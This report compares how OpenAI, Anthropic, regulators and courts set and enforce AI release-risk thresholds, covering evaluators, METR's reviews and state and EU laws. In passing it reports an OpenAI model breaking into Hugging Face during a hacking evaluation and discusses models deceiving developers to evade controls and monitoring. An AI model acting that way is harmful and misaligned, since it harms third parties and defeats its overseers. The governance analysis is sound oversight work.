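OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model, but the CEO, or someone the CEO names, makes the final decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group, because the group cannot "filibuster". The leaders appoint the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, so an adviser who objects too often may not get another term.

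Only the board's Safety and Security Committee has a stated power to overrule the CEO. It can demand information, reverse a decision or order a different course. But a release doesn't have to wait for the committee's approval, so its objection might not come until people are already using the model.

The advisers review proposed changes to the framework, including its thresholds, and make a recommendation, but the leadership decides. The CEO can therefore both rule on whether a model has reached a threshold and change that threshold, subject to the board. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisers' recommendation, which gives them a chance to notice if the leaders ignore that advice.

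### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft each risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the CEO and the responsible scaling officer approve it. The responsible scaling officer is an employee who implements the policy and interprets unclear wording. Together, the officer and the CEO decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may go on to train or release.

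The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see the report after that decision. The Trust's members own no shares in Anthropic but can elect a majority of its directors. On 29 April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the right to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

The Trust can block a decision directly only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the risk report. This extra check is sensible because the argument that others already pose the same risk is easy to abuse. However, the CEO and the officer control how the report makes its case, so they have some influence over whether it appears to depend on that argument heavily enough to need the Trust's approval.

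| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts and internal critics |
| Who decides | The CEO or the CEO's nominee | The CEO and the responsible scaling officer |
| Who can overrule them | The board's safety committee | Nobody named in the policy, except that the board and Trust can withhold approval in the case above |
| Who can change a threshold | The leadership, after hearing the advisers | The board, after a proposal from the CEO and officer and consultation with the Trust |

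Anthropic's rule for changing thresholds is stricter, but the thresholds have still changed. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had updated it four times by July. Three of those updates revised the definition of a capability threshold.

The July revision concerned the threshold for automated research. One way for a model to cross it is for AI's contribution to double the rate of AI progress. Suppose more chips and better algorithms normally multiply the effective computing power behind new models by 9 each year. Doubling that rate would mean a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Now suppose chips run short, and progress would fall to a factor of 3 without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 9 (3 × 3). AI has doubled the rate relative to what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect acceleration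 and in this case the earlier trend might simply continue.

That definition is defensible. But Anthropic adopted it on 8 July, and its August risk report assessed the models as they stood a week later. An outsider can't tell how much the choice of definition affected the result.

Employees also provide a check. At least 200 of them receive each risk report in full; until July, everyone with ordinary clearance did. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and they can take a complaint about the officer to a board member. About once a year, an outside firm or organisation reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

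### What the competitor clauses permit

OpenAI's clause lets it weaken its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it meets the other conditions described earlier. OpenAI's advisers also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, but OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much this affected their advice.

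Anthropic's current commitments describe when competitors' behaviour would oblige it to slow down. Its two promises to delay apply only to models that cross the automated-research threshold, so a model that was dangerous only in biology wouldn't trigger them.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of everyone else | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
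| All competitors with such models clearly have strong safety measures | To delay until it matches them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | Only to consider a pause |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out. It matters most because Anthropic thinks a race against less careful developers is likely enough to prepare for.

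The clauses also have different effects when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose both companies think there is a 60% chance that a rival is careless. OpenAI must keep its safeguards because it hasn't confirmed that the rival is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay because it lacks strong evidence that the rival is careful. OpenAI's clause has the better-placed burden of proof, but it permits reducing safeguards, which is worse than not delaying. At both companies, the people who judge the evidence about a competitor work for the company that would benefit from a looser requirement.

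### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access.

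Anthropic announced a partnership of this kind with the consulting firm Accenture in September and one with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners. Bank examiners also work for an agency that can give the bank orders, while METR can only publish its findings.

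OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that the company would also give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements for four organisations.

| Evaluator | Access | Subject | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Like an employee's, for six people | Risk assessments | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
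| Accenture, at Anthropic | Less than METR's | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls | Public reports, including the limits on the work |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | On site for six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
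| METR and Goodfire, at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Parts of OpenAI's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring | Independent reports, which OpenAI can redact for confidential information and ask to delay |

OpenAI's pilot falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI cited its commitments under a White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. Companies promised under that accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI's pilot may well meet that commitment.

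A narrow scope has some advantages, since Transluce can probably learn a good deal about one set of tests in six weeks. But a company that chooses the scope can also steer evaluators away from whatever it least wants examined. This makes it valuable that Apollo negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". If evaluators report that they found no sabotage during internal use, readers need to know whether they saw every internal system or only two.

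Independence also depends on money. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. That is easier for a nonprofit such as METR than for Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators, what they should see or how they should report.

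One solution would be to charge all large developers a levy and have an outside body distribute the money to evaluators. An evaluator could then criticise a company without risking its income, although it could still lose access to that company. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare them but also means it has to stay on good terms with both.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

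METR wrote its October review before it gained its new access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

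In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supported its argument by claiming that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

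A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the reason for a low risk matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 2% chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the risk is 0.1% (0.10 × 0.02 × 0.50). If the next model has a 40% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 2%, even if the other two probabilities stay the same. Anthropic says in its policy that it expects arguments from limited capability to work mainly at first. METR's agreement about July's models therefore provides little reassurance about later models.

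METR published two more reviews in November, after receiving extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that July's models posed a low catastrophic risk, but concludes that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic has to arrange an outside review of a heavily redacted report only if the Trust requests one or Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed its automated-research threshold. An evaluator who publicly disagrees with Anthropic's conclusion can't trigger this requirement.

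The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that deeper access can give an assessor evidence it cannot publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

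The November reviewers saw more than the October reviewers did, but they had to withhold much of what persuaded them, while the October review had no redactions. Deeper access probably makes METR's conclusions more accurate, but readers can check less of the reasoning and have to trust METR more.

### Laws that make companies follow their own thresholds

The main AI safety laws in the European Union, California and New York leave most of the thresholds to developers.

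The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Most do so by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter writes its own framework, defines its own risk levels and explains when it would accept the remaining risk. The European Commission, which has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, can then dispute whether those choices are good enough.

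California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. They must describe the thresholds they use, but the law doesn't set them. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would also have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but that ban isn't in the final law.

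| Law | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Demand information, test a model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
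| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Seek penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

The numbers in these laws mostly determine which companies and events the laws cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the possible harm, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident. None of these laws limits how likely such an event may be, which is the harder part of a risk threshold to set.

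The Commission's power to withdraw a model is the closest thing to an externally set limit. An official who uses it must decide that a particular risk is too high, but doesn't have to specify the threshold in advance.

Penalising broken promises can also encourage companies to promise little. Suppose one developer's published framework requires its safeguards to stop 99% of attempts to get help with weapons, and they stop 98%. A second developer's framework requires 90%, and its safeguards stop 91%. The first developer has the safer product but has broken its own framework, while the second has complied. To prevent this, a regulator needs a minimum standard or the power to reject weak frameworks.

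The case for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows what the minimum should be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but people may get hurt if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, while the state gains ways to verify their claims. The report describes the law as a first step and recommends that California strengthen independent assessment and make sure the state learns enough about serious incidents.

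Incident reporting also has a gap. In California, an incident without injuries or enormous damage qualifies as reportable only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and does so in a way that reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies, because it happened during an evaluation, but one meant to measure hacking skill rather than deception. A definition that leaves such a case in doubt will leave out many of the near misses from which a regulator could learn most.

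### How OpenAI turned legal duties into procedure

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the one OpenAI needs under the EU Code. Most of the document assigns tasks. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in the United States, and another, in Ireland, is responsible for compliance in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk in the EU.

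When an employee, a user or a monitoring system finds a possible safety incident, staff follow a written plan to judge its severity, contain it and find the cause. They also check whether the law requires a report and by when. OpenAI must decide every six months whether to update its safety report on its most capable models, and review the whole framework every year. If it materially changes the framework, it must show the change to two boards and publish its reasons within 30 days.

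These procedures make it harder to forget an incident or change a rule quietly. They have had less effect on the thresholds. For cyberattacks and biology, the framework has three tiers, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical levels almost word for word. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but gives no figure for those levels. It refers readers who want more detail on release decisions to the section of the *Preparedness Framework* that gives the CEO the final decision.

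The law did make OpenAI add harmful manipulation as one of its four systemic risks, after OpenAI had removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not yet defined tiers for it, partly because it thinks monitoring suits this risk better than pre-release tests.

The split between the two documents may also matter in court. When OpenAI (2026) announced the legal framework, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as covering practices that go beyond the law. California can penalise a developer for not following the framework it published under SB 53, but the instruction to halt development at the Critical level appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*. Failing to follow that instruction would therefore probably not, by itself, violate SB 53.

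### Federal action without a published threshold

The US government has stopped the deployment of models without publishing any standard for doing so. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

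These events show that a government can act within days, which weakens the complaint that public authorities are always too slow. They also show the problems with secrecy, since a developer can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials acted on a safety finding or for some other reason. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still withholding details in early November.

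Courts may set a standard after harm has occurred. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the case reaches a judgment, the court may have to decide which safeguards a careful developer would have used, which would give other developers a strong reason to use them. But a lawsuit takes years and would come far too late to prevent a biological attack.

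### Who ought to decide

The case for **companies** is that they know their models well and can act quickly. They see the training data, the test results and how people use the model. OpenAI needed only a few days of tests to see that Astra might have Critical capability, and less than a month more to confirm it. But a company loses money when it finds its own model too dangerous. A disaster could cost it far more, but that is a weak deterrent when the harm is unlikely, falls mostly on strangers and could exceed anything the company could pay. Companies can also misjudge their own models, as OpenAI did when it underestimated the one that broke into Hugging Face. Their knowledge and speed justify having them run the tests, but don't give them any special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

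**Regulators** have a better claim to that authority because they answer to elected governments and don't profit from a release. Many countries regulate nuclear plants and aircraft this way. Critics doubt that agencies can hire enough experts or resist pressure from politicians and industry. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives incident reports. Companies also try to influence which government regulates them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill, which would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than nothing.

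A regulator can reduce these problems by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for each decision and letting companies appeal to a court. Anthropic's own policy largely supports the principle of outside review, since it says that having third parties judge every frontier developer's case is probably the best way to apply its safety recommendations.

**Standards bodies** could settle how to measure a model so that developers' scores can be compared. At present, one developer can allow a jailbreak one attempt to succeed and another can allow fifteen. But standards take years to write, and developers employ many of the people who know enough to write them. Standards bodies could respond by updating their test methods often and including independent evaluators. They have no mandate to decide how many deaths are tolerable, so they should probably confine themselves to methods.

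Finally, the case for **public participation** is that the people who bear the risk should have a say in it. They can weigh a tradeoff even though few of them can judge a virology test or a classifier and much of the evidence is secret. In the earlier fraud example, the developer could prevent 100 scam texts a month but would wrongly refuse 3,000 harmless requests. A panel of ordinary users can judge whether that is worthwhile at least as well as an engineer can. For catastrophic risks, a panel could weigh the benefits of a release against a yearly chance of disaster. However, people find it hard to reason about chances as small as 1 in 10,000, and how the organisers word the question may influence the answer.

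These claims are mostly compatible. Companies can take the measurements, outside evaluators can check them using common standards, and a public authority can set the limits after hearing from the people they affect. The public authority's role is the weak point, because current laws mostly don't set limits and the federal government's standard is secret.

### Severe harms and contested content

The same body should probably not set limits for both biological weapons and political jokes. Almost everyone agrees that a pandemic would be terrible, but people disagree about how likely a model is to contribute to one and which precautions are worth their drawbacks. Some of the evidence is also too dangerous to publish. A public authority with security clearance and the power to stop a release is well suited to setting the limits for biological weapons.

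People disagree at a more basic level about contested content, such as harsh criticism of a religion, sexual fiction for adults or an argument about immigration, because they cannot agree on whether it is harmful or legitimate. An official who can withdraw a model over biological risks could also threaten to withdraw it for criticising the government. That threat is less credible if authority over biological risks is kept separate from authority over contested content.

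Keeping governments out isn't obviously fair either, because a few companies then choose what hundreds of millions of people can easily discuss with a chatbot. Letting users and deployers change the defaults helps, as OpenAI's Model Spec already does for many rules. Companies can also draw on public input when they set the defaults. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and only about half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. The experiment showed that Anthropic's rules weren't the only reasonable ones, though not that the public's were better.

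Most everyday harms are not contested on free speech grounds. Nobody defends a right to steal security codes, for example, so a consumer regulator could set a minimum standard for preventing bank fraud. The bodies that already oversee banks, medicines and child protection know these harms much better than a new agency for catastrophic risk would.

Harmful manipulation is the hardest risk to assign to an authority. Election interference can be severe enough to concern the authority that handles catastrophes, but a rule against "manipulation" could easily extend to ordinary persuasion. That authority could avoid this by regulating conduct rather than opinions, for example by limiting a model's ability to run ten thousand fake accounts, whatever they argue for. A regulator could also require developers to publish how often their models refuse lawful political questions, without dictating the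 answers.
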